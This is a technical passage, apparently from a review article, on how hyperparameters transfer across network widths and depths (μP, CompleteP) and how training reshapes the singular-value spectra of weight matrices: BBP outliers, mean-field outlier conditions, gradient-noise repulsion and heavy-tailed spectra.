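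Yang, Hu and colleagues tested the idea at scale in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a transformer with 40 million parameters and used the resulting settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and tuning took 7% as much compute as the large training run. The best-known GPT-3 model is much larger, with 175 billion parameters. They also tuned a 13-million-parameter model to train a version of BERT with 350 million parameters, and again did better than the published results. *Tensor Programs V* derived the Adam version of μP by heuristic arguments, which Yang and Littwin later made rigorous.

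Successful transfer doesn't imply that the small and large models compute the same thing. Vyas, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues compared networks of different widths in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths at Realistic Scales* (2023). Early in training, the wide networks had nearly identical loss curves and agreed on individual test examples. This agreement lasted throughout training on CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet and language modeling the differences grew during training.

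Part of the difference between narrow and wide networks comes from random initialization, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes that part. But averages of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrow networks also differ systematically from the infinite-width limit. The infinite-width theory becomes less accurate on the harder tasks and longer training runs that matter most in practice.

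### Scaling the depth

μP in its original form only specifies how to scale the width. Large models also get deeper, and nearly all of them are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input:

x_{l+1} = x_l + L^(−γ) F_l(x_l)

L is now the number of blocks, F_l is the computation inside one block, and γ determines how much each block's contribution shrinks as the network gets deeper.

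At initialization, the L contributions are roughly independent, so their sum has size L^(1/2−γ). With γ = 1/2, the sum stays at order 1 and, as Simon and colleagues explain, the activations diffuse from block to block like a particle under random forces. With γ = 1, the random contributions average out, and the activations change smoothly with depth.

The choice of γ also affects how much each block can learn. Training can align the blocks' changes, so that their sum grows like L instead of √L. If each F_l changes by ε, the final activations can then change by L^(1−γ) ε. Every block can therefore change by an amount of order 1 when γ = 1, but when γ = 1/2 the changes have to shrink like 1/√L. In a network of 100 blocks, each can then change only about a tenth as much. With changes this small, each block behaves almost as a linear function of its own weights, even if the network as a whole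 learns features.

Dey and colleagues make this argument in *Don't Be Lazy: CompleteP Enables Compute-Efficient Deep Transformers* (2025). CompleteP extends μP with γ = 1 and adjusts the other training settings to match. In their experiments with language models, the best learning rate carried over between depths, and compute efficiency improved by 12 to 34% over the previous best method. These results favor γ = 1 for transformers. Simon and colleagues note that the two scalings lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions, but they think it is unclear which limit is more important to study.

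Besides growing in width and depth, transformers can have more attention heads, larger heads or longer contexts. Some models contain many alternative feedforward parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so the number of experts can grow too. Each kind of growth has its own possible limits.

### Why transfer works, and where it fails

The existence of a limit doesn't fully explain why the best learning rate transfers so well across widths. It implies that the best learning rate converges as width grows, but not that it gets close to its limit at widths small enough to be useful. Simon and colleagues point out that the widths of real models are much smaller than the sizes of their datasets, so the infinite-width argument doesn't directly apply.

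A simple calculation shows what would be enough. Let u be the logarithm of the learning rate, and suppose the final loss at width n is

L_n(u) = L_∞(u) + g(u)/n

for a smooth function g. The best u then differs from its infinite-width value by an amount of order 1/n. Near a minimum the loss is approximately quadratic, so using the slightly wrong u costs only about 1/n². Tuning at 16 times the width would reduce this cost by a factor of 256, while the gap in loss between finite and infinite networks would shrink only by a factor of 16. A small model can therefore predict the best learning rate well while still being a much worse model.

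Real networks need not satisfy this assumption. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) construct artificial problems in which tuning a small model has no advantage over tuning the large one directly, even with μP. They propose that transfer usually works because one part of the improvement in loss is nearly the same at all widths and determines the best learning rate, while the rest improves with width but has little influence on that choice. Simon and colleagues cite this paper among several with evidence that a few spectral statistics stabilize quickly across widths under μP and approximately determine the best settings. The evidence so far is mostly empirical, so it can't guarantee transfer for a new architecture or task.

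Some settings don't transfer even when the learning rate does. *Tensor Programs V* excludes dropout and weight decay (which pulls weights toward zero during training) because the best amount of regularization depends on both the model's size and the amount of data. Changing the batch size also requires changing the learning rate, which should grow roughly in proportion to the batch size under plain gradient descent and with the square root of the batch size under Adam.

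A more basic problem is that the theory keeps the dataset and the length of training fixed as the width grows. Simon and colleagues think explaining transfer will probably require a limit in which the model and the dataset grow together.

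## How training pushes singular values out of the random bulk

Trained layers often have a few singular values above the Marchenko-Pastur edge. Training can produce them because a gradient step adds a low-rank matrix, which probabilists call a spike, to the random initial weights. A spike pushes a singular value past the edge only if it is strong enough. The classical threshold is derived for spikes that are independent of the random matrix, but most spikes that a network learns depend on it.

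### When a spike becomes visible

Let X be a random N × M matrix whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1/N, where N is the longer side and q = M/N. Its singular values end at 1 + √q. Now add a spike of strength θ, where u and v are unit vectors chosen without regard to X:

W = X + θ u vᵀ

One might expect the largest singular value to grow steadily with θ. Instead, in the limit of large matrices, it stays at the edge of the bulk until θ reaches q^(1/4). Above this threshold, one singular value s leaves the bulk, with

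s² = (1 + θ²)(q + θ²) / θ²

This is the BBP transition, named after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who proved a version of it for covariance matrices in 2005. Florent Benaych-Georges and Raj Rao Nadakuditi treated rectangular matrices in 2012. Staats and colleagues corrected inflated singular values by solving the same equation for θ.

For a square matrix, the threshold is 1, the bulk ends at 2 and the outlier is at θ + 1/θ. A spike of strength 0.8 therefore produces no outlier. The largest singular value is still 2, and its singular vectors are unrelated to u and v. A spike of strength 2 produces an outlier at 2.5. The squared cosine between the outlier's singular vectors and the true directions is 1 − 1/θ², or 0.75 here. Just above the threshold, the alignment is weak, with a squared cosine of only 0.17 at θ = 1.1.

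The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let u′ and v′ be the singular vectors that belong to s, so that Wv′ = su′ and Wᵀu′ = sv′. Substituting W = X + θuvᵀ and solving for the overlaps gives

u·u′ = θ s g₁ (v·v′)  and  v·v′ = θ s g₂ (u·u′)

where g₁ and g₂ are the averages of 1/(s² − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of XXᵀ and XᵀX. Multiplying the two equations together leaves

θ² s² g₁ g₂ = 1

As s increases from the edge of the bulk, s²g₁g₂ falls from a finite value toward zero, so the equation has a solution only if θ is large enough. For a square matrix, s²g₁g₂ equals 1 at the edge, so the threshold for θ is 1.

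The calculation relies twice on the spike being independent of X. First, u has no preferred direction relative to X, so uᵀ(s² − XXᵀ)⁻¹u equals the average g₁. Second, it drops the cross term uᵀ(s² − XXᵀ)⁻¹Xv, which is negligible only if u is unrelated to Xv.

### Why a gradient step is nearly a spike

A gradient step on one example has rank one, but training normally uses many examples at once. Consider the first layer of a network with one hidden layer and output weights a_i. A gradient step adds to the i-th row of the weight matrix

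η a_i × (average over examples of e φ′(h_i) x₀)

where e is the target minus the output. If the slope φ′ were constant, every row would be a multiple of the same vector, the average of e x₀. The update would then have rank one no matter how many examples it used. In a nonlinear network the slopes vary around their mean, but they vary differently from neuron to neuron, and much of this variation cancels in the average over examples. In the proportional limit, the rank-one part dominates.

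Ba, Erdogdu, Suzuki and colleagues proved this in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) for networks with one hidden layer and random inputs. They showed that the spike aligns the first-layer weights with the linear part of the target function, then refitted the output layer to see whether the step had helped. With a moderate learning rate, the network did better than with random features but could not beat the best linear predictor. It could beat that predictor for some targets when the learning rate grew with the width.

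Researchers later studied what else one step can learn. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) showed that a large enough step adds several spikes, which correspond to polynomial features of different degrees. *How two-layer neural networks learn, one (giant) step at a time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) showed that one step can learn only one direction if the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension. Several steps can learn more directions for suitable targets.

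To follow an outlier through many steps, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solved a simpler model. A linear student with a single weight matrix learns from a teacher whose matrix is uvᵀ. With unlimited data and uncorrelated Gaussian inputs of variance 1, each gradient step moves the student a fraction ε of the way to the teacher, so after t steps

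W_t = (1 − ε)^t W₀ + [1 − (1 − ε)^t] u vᵀ

Training strengthens the spike and shrinks the random part at the same time. If the initial bulk has scale σ, an outlier appears once

[1 − (1 − ε)^t] / [(1 − ε)^t σ] > q^(1/4)

This is the classical threshold, with the spike measured relative to the remaining noise. For a square matrix with σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the ratio of spike to remaining noise is 0.88 after six steps, and the spike is still hidden in the bulk. After the seventh step the ratio is 1.09, the bulk ends at 0.957 and there is an outlier at 0.960. The largest singular value has fallen from 2 to 0.96 by then, so an outlier doesn't imply that training has increased any singular value.

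In the same example, any step size ε between 0.5 and 1 produces an outlier in the first update, and ε = 1 takes the student to the teacher in that single step. Between 1 and 2, the student overshoots at every step but still converges, and above 2 it diverges. Park and colleagues report that the boundaries between these regimes keep roughly the same shape in nonlinear and multilayer networks, though the exact formulas apply only to the linear model.

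### Spikes that depend on the initial weights

In this linear model, the teacher determines u and v, so they are independent of the student's initial weights, but in a deeper network they depend on them. For example, in the network with two hidden layers from the Tensor Programs section, the update to W₂ is proportional to δ₂x₁ᵀ. Since δ₂ contains the slopes φ′(W₂x₁), it depends on W₂ even at the first step, unless φ is linear.

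A second source of dependence appears after one step. The output weights have gained a multiple of x₂ = φ(W₂x₁), so the next δ₂ contains a component along the layer's response to x₁. If φ is linear and the output error keeps the same sign, the next update to W₂ contains a positive multiple of (W₂x₁)x₁ᵀ, which strengthens the random matrix's existing response to x₁.

A single spike of this form shows how badly the classical formula can fail. Let X be square and let v be a unit vector independent of X, but replace u with Xv, which has length close to 1. Then

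W = X + θ (Xv)vᵀ = X (I + θ v vᵀ)

A spike of strength θ = 0.8 now gives W an outlier at 2.16, although an independent spike of the same strength would be hidden in the bulk. The threshold has dropped from 1 to √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The sign of θ also matters. With θ = −0.8, the spike partly cancels what X does to v, and W has no outlier above the bulk. The classical formula contains only θ², so it gives the same answer for both signs.

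### Two levels of mean-field theory

In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) derived a condition for outliers that allows this kind of dependence. They used dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method from the physics of disordered magnets that replaces a large system of interacting units with one typical unit. That unit receives random noise and feedback whose statistics must match its own.

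Their formulas cover rectangular matrices, but the square case is easier to read. Suppose the entries of W₀ have variance 1/n and training adds S spikes:

W = W₀ + (1/n) Σ_t g_t x_tᵀ

Here x_t is a vector of the layer's input activations, and g_t is the matching vector of backpropagated errors, multiplied by factors such as the learning rate. The size of the entries in both vectors doesn't depend on the width.

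The first level of the theory describes training. It summarizes the spikes with four tables of numbers:

- C_x(t, s) and C_g(t, s) are correlation functions, the averages over neurons of x_t x_s and g_t g_s.
- R_x(t, s) is a response function, the average change in x_t per small change in the Gaussian part of W₀ᵀg_s.
- R_g(t, s) is the average change in g_t per small change in the Gaussian part of W₀x_s.

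If the spikes were independent of the initial weights, both response functions would be zero. Otherwise, W₀x_t equals a Gaussian part with covariance C_x plus the feedback term Σ_s R_x(t, s) g_s. This is the Tensor Programs rule for matrix multiplication, and the response functions are the average derivatives in the rule's correction term. The training equations determine all four tables one step at a time.

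At the second level, Lauditi and colleagues compute the singular values of the trained matrix. They introduce a probe vector that evolves under repeated multiplication by WᵀW, in an artificial time unrelated to training. The probe's average response to a small push gives the bulk of the spectrum. A fixed number of spikes affects only a vanishing share of the n directions, so the bulk still follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. The probe's overlaps with the vectors x_t and g_t diverge at an outlier, so they can be used to locate the outliers.

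These overlaps and their response functions satisfy 4S linear equations. In the square case, their coefficients form the matrix

A(z) =
[ 1/G,  0,  −(C_x + R_x),  −C_x ]
[ 0,  1/G,  −R_xᵀ,  −R_xᵀ ]
[ −(C_g + R_g),  −C_g,  1 − G,  0 ]
[ −R_gᵀ,  −R_gᵀ,  0,  1 − G ]

Each entry is an S × S block, and 1/G and 1 − G multiply the identity matrix. The function G(z) is the average of 1/(z − λ) over the Marchenko-Pastur law. The outliers of WᵀW are the values of z outside the bulk at which

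det A(z) = 0

With one spike, we can solve this by hand. Suppose x is independent of W₀ with mean square 1, and g has mean square θ². Then R_x = 0 and the condition reduces to

1/G(z) − 1 = θ² + 2R_g

For a square matrix, z = 1/G + 1/(1 − G), and G = 1/2 at the upper edge, so an outlier requires θ² + 2R_g > 1. Setting R_g to zero gives the classical threshold. In the example with u = Xv, g is θW₀x and R_g = θ. With θ = 0.8, the right side is 0.64 + 1.6 = 2.24, which gives z = 4.69 and a singular value of 2.16, as before. The response function contributes the 1.6, more than two thirds of the right side.

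With more spikes, the calculation has to be numerical. The researchers scan z for points where the smallest singular value of A(z) drops almost to zero. They define the BBP time as the first training step at which such a point exists outside the bulk.

The theory requires the number of spikes to stay fixed as the width grows. Its derivation uses a formal path integral, a common method in physics but not a rigorous proof. Comparisons with simulations are therefore important.

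### Outliers in nonlinear networks

For nonlinear networks, Lauditi and colleagues take the infinite-width limit under μP. Every example in every step contributes a spike, so T steps with batches of B examples give S = BT spikes, a number that stays fixed as the width grows. An output multiplier γ controls how strongly the network learns features. As γ goes to zero, training approaches the kernel regime.

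One test of the theory used a tanh network with three hidden layers. The inputs x had 10 coordinates, and the target was z + z²/2, where z is the component of x along one fixed direction. The theory accurately predicted the similarities between hidden activations during training, as well as the largest eigenvalues of the hidden weight matrices. In a second test, a network with two hidden layers was trained on small random batches. Its largest eigenvalue followed an irregular path that depended on the batches, and the determinant condition reproduced that path.

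The researchers next tested image classifiers. They trained convolutional residual networks with five residual blocks on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps, using batches of 128 images and μP scaling. They rearranged a convolutional layer's weights into a matrix to compute its singular values. In the second convolution of the first block, a few singular values left the bulk during training, while the bulk hardly changed. The outliers followed similar paths at widths from 256 to 2,048 channels.

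The CIFAR-10 result supports two of the theory's qualitative predictions, a stable bulk and outliers that depend little on width. It doesn't test the formula for the positions of the outliers, because the researchers did not solve the outlier equations for these networks. The computation needed for the determinant grows like S³, and treating every image in every batch as a spike would give S = 128,000 and a matrix with 512,000 rows.

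CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes. On ImageNet and in language models, which have far more outputs, the same researchers found that training changes the bulk itself.

### The top outlier and the largest stable learning rate

The infinite-width theory can't describe how training differs between widths, so Lauditi and colleagues also studied deep linear networks in the proportional limit. The inputs are random, the target is a linear function, possibly with noise, and the numbers of outputs C and training steps T stay fixed.

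Linearity keeps the number of spikes small because it makes the backpropagated vector for each output the same for every example. The sum over examples then reduces to one outer product per output and step, so S = CT even though the number of examples is proportional to the width. In simulations, C outliers emerged from an unchanged bulk, close to where the theory predicted.

In the simplest of these networks, the largest outlier also limits the learning rate. With one hidden layer of width n, first-layer weights W whose entries start with variance 1, and output weights w, the neural tangent kernel is determined by the matrix

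WᵀW/n + (|w|²/n) I

The second term raises every eigenvalue by the same amount, so an outlier of WᵀW/n is also an outlier of the NTK. This simple relation holds when the number of examples is much larger than the input dimension.

Gradient descent on the squared error multiplies the error along an NTK eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − ηλ at each step. If ηλ is above 2, the error changes sign and grows, so the largest stable learning rate is about 2/λ_max. In the linear μP network with one input described earlier, the NTK rose from 2 to 2.32 after one step, which lowers this limit from 1 to 0.86.

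In the proportional linear networks, λ_max likewise increases during training until ηλ_max reaches the stability limit, known as the edge of stability. Under μP, this growth is almost the same at different widths once the outlier has left the bulk. The largest stable learning rate then changes little with width and can be calculated from the predicted λ_max. Under the neural tangent parametrization, the growth depends strongly on width, and the networks approach the kernel regime as they get wider.

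This provides a mechanism for learning rate transfer. Two networks of different widths can have different losses but nearly the same λ_max, and so nearly the same maximum stable learning rate. However, the best learning rate can be lower than this maximum, and the evidence comes from linear networks trained on random data. The assumption of a few outliers above a fixed bulk also fails for large language models, where transfer is most valuable.

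### Outliers that disappear again

Further training can also push an outlier back into the bulk. In *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) found this for a linear model with noisy targets. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The student learns a square matrix A from inputs with at least as many examples as dimensions. The teacher is θvvᵀ, and independent Gaussian noise is added to its outputs. The input data vary strongly along some directions and weakly along others, and the model allows only two levels, given by input singular values of 1 and λ₋. After time t, a direction with input singular value λ has

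- a fraction e^(−λ²t) of its random initial weights left,
- learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λ²t) of the teacher, and
- absorbed noise in proportion to (1 − e^(−λ²t))/λ.

With λ₋ = 0.1, the student has learned nearly all of the teacher along the strong directions by time 10, but only 10% along the weak ones. By time 1,000 it has also learned the weak directions, but the noise along them is ten times as large as along the strong ones. This extra noise widens the bulk, which can then absorb the outlier.

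Coeurdoux and colleagues identify three possible outcomes. A weak teacher never produces an outlier, an intermediate one produces a temporary outlier, and a strong one produces an outlier that persists. In their simulations with 500 × 500 matrices, λ₋ = 0.1 and θ = 6, the outlier emerged and later disappeared, as predicted. The intermediate case doesn't occur if the inputs vary almost equally in all directions. With fewer examples than input dimensions, the temporary outlier generally lasts for less time, because some directions keep their initial noise forever.

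Within that period, the overlap between the outlier's eigenvector and v rises to a maximum and then falls. The researchers call the time of this maximum the optimal stopping time. It is optimal for recovering the teacher's direction, but they leave a rigorous analysis of the test error to future work.

The researchers found the same three outcomes when they simulated inputs with a continuous range of singular values from 0.1 to 5, drawn from a power law, so the result doesn't depend on having two levels of input variation. It does depend on label noise. Without noise, the random part of A would only shrink, as in the model of Park and colleagues with ε below 1, where an outlier never returns to the bulk.

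This mechanism may help explain why Staats and colleagues could not remove memorized wrong labels from networks trained long past perfect accuracy. In both cases, prolonged training on noisy labels makes the rule harder to separate from the noise in the spectrum. The comparison is loose because the solvable model has a single linear layer and its spectrum consists of the eigenvalues of A + Aᵀ. The researchers chose this matrix because it is easier to analyze than AAᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of A.

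## When training changes the whole spectrum

The bulk did not stay fixed when Lauditi and colleagues moved from CIFAR-10 to larger tasks. They trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, for one pass through ImageNet. In a hidden convolution with 256 channels, most of the singular values shifted downward while a tail of large ones grew past the Marchenko-Pastur edge. They also trained six-layer transformers with widths from 192 to 1,536 on 4 billion tokens of C4, a large collection of web text. The transformers' spectra did not fit a fixed bulk with a few outliers either.

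### The number of outputs

Lauditi and colleagues propose that the number of outputs determines whether training changes the whole spectrum. The effect depends on how many different directions the updates cover, and in a linear network each step adds at most one direction per output. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, while the language models choose among about 50,000 tokens, 65 times the width of the 768-neuron model. The number of training examples can't explain the contrast by itself, because the CIFAR-10 networks saw 128,000 images, far more than their width, and their bulk hardly changed.

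The proposed model is a linear network with D inputs, one hidden layer of n neurons and C outputs. The first-layer weights W₀ (n × D) and the output weights A (n × C) start with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1. The targets come from a random C × D matrix B. With unlimited data, one gradient step gives

W₁ = W₀ + (γ/√C) A B

where γ is now the output multiplier times the learning rate. If C grows in proportion to D, this update changes a fixed share of all the directions instead of adding a fixed number of spikes. This is easiest to see when the hidden layer is much wider than both C and D. The columns of W₀ and A are then nearly perpendicular to each other, so

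W₁ᵀW₁/n ≈ I + γ² BᵀB/C

The nonzero eigenvalues of BᵀB/C follow a Marchenko-Pastur law. Suppose γ = 1. If C = D/4, a quarter of the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁/n lie between 2 and 10, and the rest stay at 1. If C = 4D, a single step moves every eigenvalue to between 1.25 and 3.25, so the whole bulk changes and no outlier appears.

At finite width, the upper edge is higher by a fraction of about (D/n)[√χ + χ/(γ²(1 + √χ))], where χ = C/D. For C = 4D and γ = 1, this fraction is 3.3D/n, or about 3% when the layer is 100 times as wide as its input. The largest eigenvalue can therefore still become independent of width, which would help learning rates transfer, but in this example it does so only when the layer is very wide.

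The model covers only the first training step. At that point W₀, A and B are independent, so the spectrum can be calculated exactly, even for deeper linear networks. Later steps create correlations between the layers, which Lauditi and colleagues leave for future work. The random targets also differ from language data, where some tokens are thousands of times as common as others.

The wide-layer formula can't explain the downward shift on ImageNet either, because its update only raises eigenvalues. Part of that shift could come from how the plot is scaled. Dividing by the trained matrix's typical entry size, for instance, would move most of the histogram to the left as the tail grew. But training can also shrink the random weights. This happens in the linear model of Park and colleagues, even though the teacher has rank one, because the student starts with a random error in every output.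 The one-step model has no such shrinkage because it ignores the network's initial outputs, which are negligible only in very wide layers.

### When many spikes merge with the bulk

Learned directions have to be stronger to stand apart from the noise when there are many of them. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, calculated how much stronger. They add a signal to an N × M noise matrix with N ≥ M and entry variance σ²/N. The signal has κM equal singular values θ, where κ stays fixed as the matrix grows. Let G(z) be the average of 1/(z − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which determines their density. It satisfies

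G = (1 − κ)/b + κa/(ab − θ²)

with a = 1 − σ²qG and b = za − σ²(1 − q). For κ = 0 only the first term remains, and it gives the Marchenko-Pastur law. The classical position of an outlier is the point where ab = θ². For κ > 0, clearing the denominators gives a quartic equation for G, which has an exact solution.

A weak signal deforms the bulk but leaves it in one piece. Above a critical strength, the spectrum splits into two continuous parts, with a share κ of the eigenvalues in the upper one. For small κ, the critical strength is

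θ²/σ² ≈ √q [1 + (3/2)(1 + √q)^(2/3) κ^(1/3)]

The threshold rises steeply at first because of the cube root. In a square matrix with σ = 1, signals in 0.1% of the directions raise the threshold θ from 1 to about 1.11.

A rough argument explains the exponent 1/3. Let δ be the amount by which θ² exceeds the classical threshold. Near the threshold, a single outlier lies about δ² above the edge of the bulk, and its position has a variance of order δ/M. The noise splits κM equal signals into a band of width about √(κδ). The band separates from the bulk only if δ² exceeds this width, so δ must be larger than about κ^(1/3).

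Simulations with 2,000 × 1,000 matrices and κ = 0.2 matched the predicted densities. The theory assumes the signal is independent of the noise, which is generally false for learned spikes. Even so, it shows that a spectrum without separate outliers can contain many learned directions. Forner and colleagues extend the calculation to signals of different strengths, including strengths that follow a power law.

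*Asymptotic behavior of eigenvalues of large rank perturbations of large random matrices* (Afanasiev, Berlyand and Kiyashko, 2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the number of spikes grows more slowly than the matrix. For symmetric matrices, it proves that sufficiently strong outliers still appear where the formula for a fixed number of spikes predicts. In the paper's simulation of a three-layer network, the number of spikes increased with the size of the matrix.

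### Gradient noise pushes singular values apart

Random batches can also change all the singular values at once. The gradient averaged over B examples has sampling noise with variance proportional to 1/B. Each step multiplies this noise by the learning rate η, so the variance it adds to the weights is proportional to η²/B. Since training needs about 1/η steps to cover a given distance, the accumulated variance is proportional to η/B. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* relates the noise level to η/B and compares the weights to a matrix whose entries take independent random steps. Freeman Dyson showed that the eigenvalues of such a matrix repel each other.

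A short calculation gives the repulsion. Let W have N rows and M ≤ N columns, and write λ_k = s_k² for the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Add a matrix E whose entries are independent with mean zero and a small variance ε². To second order, λ_k changes by

2s_k u_kᵀEv_k + |Ev_k|² + Σ_{j≠k} (s_k u_kᵀEv_j + s_j u_jᵀEv_k)² / (λ_k − λ_j)

The first term averages to zero and the second to Nε². Each square in the sum averages to (λ_k + λ_j)ε², so the average change in λ_k is

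ε² [N + Σ_{j≠k} (λ_k + λ_j)/(λ_k − λ_j)]

If two eigenvalues are 1.1 and 1, their interaction pushes the larger up by 21ε² and the smaller down by the same amount. If they are 2 and 1, each moves by only 3ε². Noise therefore keeps widening small gaps, which helps explain why trained matrices still pass the gap test. The Dyson paper finds the Wigner surmise in a teacher-student model and in a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple generative model with one visible and one hidden layer.

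Repulsion alone can't produce a heavy tail. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians and training adds independent Gaussian noise of equal variance to each, the resulting weights are also independent Gaussians, and their spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with a larger variance. Adding a teacher doesn't necessarily produce a heavy tail either. In the model of *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026), the spectrum consists of a Marchenko-Pastur bulk and spikes from the teacher.

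Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *From SGD to Spectra*, tested a theory based on this repulsion. They trained a GPT-2 model on Shakespeare, and a vision transformer and a fully connected network on images. In their histograms, the initial singular values fit the Marchenko-Pastur law. After 200 batches, too many lay near the upper edge to fit the law, and after 400, the bulk had moved to the right and a shoulder of large values had formed. Their forecasts of the eight largest singular values of a fully connected layer over 800 batches stayed close to the measured values until about batch 300.

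These forecasts are weak evidence for repulsion because they use information from the actual gradients, and any small update ΔW changes a singular value by about u_kᵀΔWv_k, with or without noise. The paper's equation also gives only about half the correct repulsion. For example, the only singular value of a one-column matrix is the column's length s. Noise increases s by (N − 1)ε²/(2s) on average, but the paper's formula gives Nε²/(4s).

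For the late stage of training, Olsen and colleagues replace the repulsion with an average restoring force and derive a density proportional to s^((N−M+1)/2) e^(−cs²). Its tail falls faster than any power of s, although they describe it as a power law. In their test, the density significantly underpredicted the number of large singular values, which they attribute to the assumption that the noise is equally strong in all directions.

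### Possible causes of a heavy tail

In a heavy-tailed spectrum, the density of large eigenvalues falls as a power law, λ^(−α), instead of ending at a sharp edge. Random matrices with independent heavy-tailed entries have such spectra, and *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* uses them as a model for trained layers. The spectrum of one AlexNet layer resembles that of a random matrix whose entries follow a power law. But the entries of trained matrices are neither independent nor heavy-tailed, as Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) point out in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, so the tail must come from how the entries are arranged.

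Gradient noise can produce power laws if its effect grows with the weight. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1/2 or 3/2, with equal probability, and then adds a small random amount. The weight usually shrinks, but rare runs of growth can make it very large. In the long run, the probability that its size exceeds x falls like x^(−p), where p is the positive power at which the random factor averages 1. Here p = 1, because 1/2 and 3/2 average 1.

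*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) showed that multiplicative noise can give the weights a heavy-tailed distribution, but left the spectrum as an open problem. The later observation that individual entries of the weight matrices are not heavy-tailed is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. The noise could still multiply whole directions of the matrix, and *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* mentions a model of this kind in which the eigenvalues may be heavy-tailed even though the entries are not.

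Heavy tails can also develop without gradient noise, as Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues showed in 2024 by training networks on the full dataset at every step. In *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026), Liu, who also worked on that study, measured how long the tail takes to appear. Liu's student network has one layer of tanh neurons and a single output with fixed weights, and it learns a function that depends on only one direction of the input. A large first Adam step creates an outlier, and later steps spread out the rest of the spectrum.

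Across input dimensions d from 200 to 1,000, the number of steps before a heavy tail appeared was roughly proportional to

Δ^(−0.63) d^0.77

where Δ is the distance between the first outlier and the bulk. The tail thus takes about 1.7 times as long to appear if d doubles and Δ stays the same. The fit explains about 68% of the variation among runs that developed a tail. The exact times also depend on several cutoffs that Liu chose to define a heavy tail, including an estimated tail exponent between 1.4 and 3.

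Adam doesn't always spread out the spectrum. Liu proves that if every gradient is a multiple of the same matrix uvᵀ, Adam's updates also have rank one, so the spectrum can spread out only if the gradient's direction varies during training. Plain gradient descent and a method that uses only the signs of the gradient produced outliers at high learning rates, but no heavy tails in the settings Liu tested. The 2024 study also found heavy tails with gradient descent, so this difference between optimizers may not be general.

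A heavy tail can also come directly from the target. This is clearest for a network with a quadratic activation function, whose output is Σ_i (w_i·x)² = xᵀWᵀWx, where the w_i are the rows of W. If such a network perfectly learns a target xᵀTx with a symmetric matrix T, then WᵀW = T. If the eigenvalues of T follow a power law, the eigenvalues of WᵀW therefore follow the same one.

With limited data, the network learns T only approximately. Suppose, for simplicity, that it learns T plus symmetric Gaussian noise whose eigenvalues lie between −2σ and 2σ. An eigenvalue of T then produces an outlier only if it is larger than σ. If the k-th eigenvalue of T is 8/k, seven of them produce outliers when σ = 1. With 16 times as much data, σ drops to 1/4 and 31 produce outliers. So as the amount of data grows, the spectrum learned from the same target changes from a bulk with a few spikes to something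 closer to a power law with α = 2.

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) is one of several studies that work out the spectra of trained quadratic networks. In Lauditi and colleagues' summary, these spectra range from a bulk with spikes to heavy tails, depending on the structure of the target and the amount of data.

In most networks, the function doesn't determine a layer's spectrum so directly. Liu gives the example of a linear network with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W₁ with SW₁ and W₂ with W₂S⁻¹ leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged but can greatly change each layer's spectrum. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in whether a given layer's spectrum has a heavy tail.

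### Telling the explanations apart

The full-batch experiments show that gradient noise isn't necessary for a heavy tail. The noise could still contribute in ordinary training, where several causes can act together.

The directions in the tail are more informative than its shape. Noise that is equally strong in all directions would leave the top singular vectors unrelated to the task. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022) reports three kinds of trained spectrum: an unchanged bulk, a bulk with one spike, and a heavy tail. In the heavy-tailed case, the space spanned by the top 100 eigenvectors aligned with the teacher's directions, and the networks generalized better than in the other two. That tail contained learned features, which favors explanations based on signal, but gradient noise concentrated in the same directions might also have contributed to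 it. Liu, whose runs had no such noise, found that a heavier tail did not always mean a lower test error.

Liu's runs also raise a problem for the explanation based on the number of outputs. The student had only one output, yet its whole spectrum changed under Adam and not under gradient descent. Lauditi and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent for CIFAR-10 but Adam for ImageNet and the language models. The language models also had weight decay, which shrinks every singular value. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the number of outputs from that of the optimizer. To separate them, one could merge the ImageNet labels into ten groups and train the same network again with Adam. If the bulk then stayed fixed, the number of outputs would be the likely cause, but if it changed as before, the optimizer would be more likely.

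## Heavy-tailed spectra as a measure of model quality

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed that the shape of a layer's spectrum indicates how well the layer has learned. According to their theory, called heavy-tailed self-regularization, a well-trained layer has learned subtle correlations from its data, which give the distribution of its eigenvalues a heavy tail. If this is right, one can compare downloaded models by their weights, without training or test data.

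### The phases of a spectrum

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* sorts the eigenvalues of WᵀW into "5+1" phases:

- Random-like: the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law.
- Bleeding-out: a few eigenvalues lie past the upper edge.
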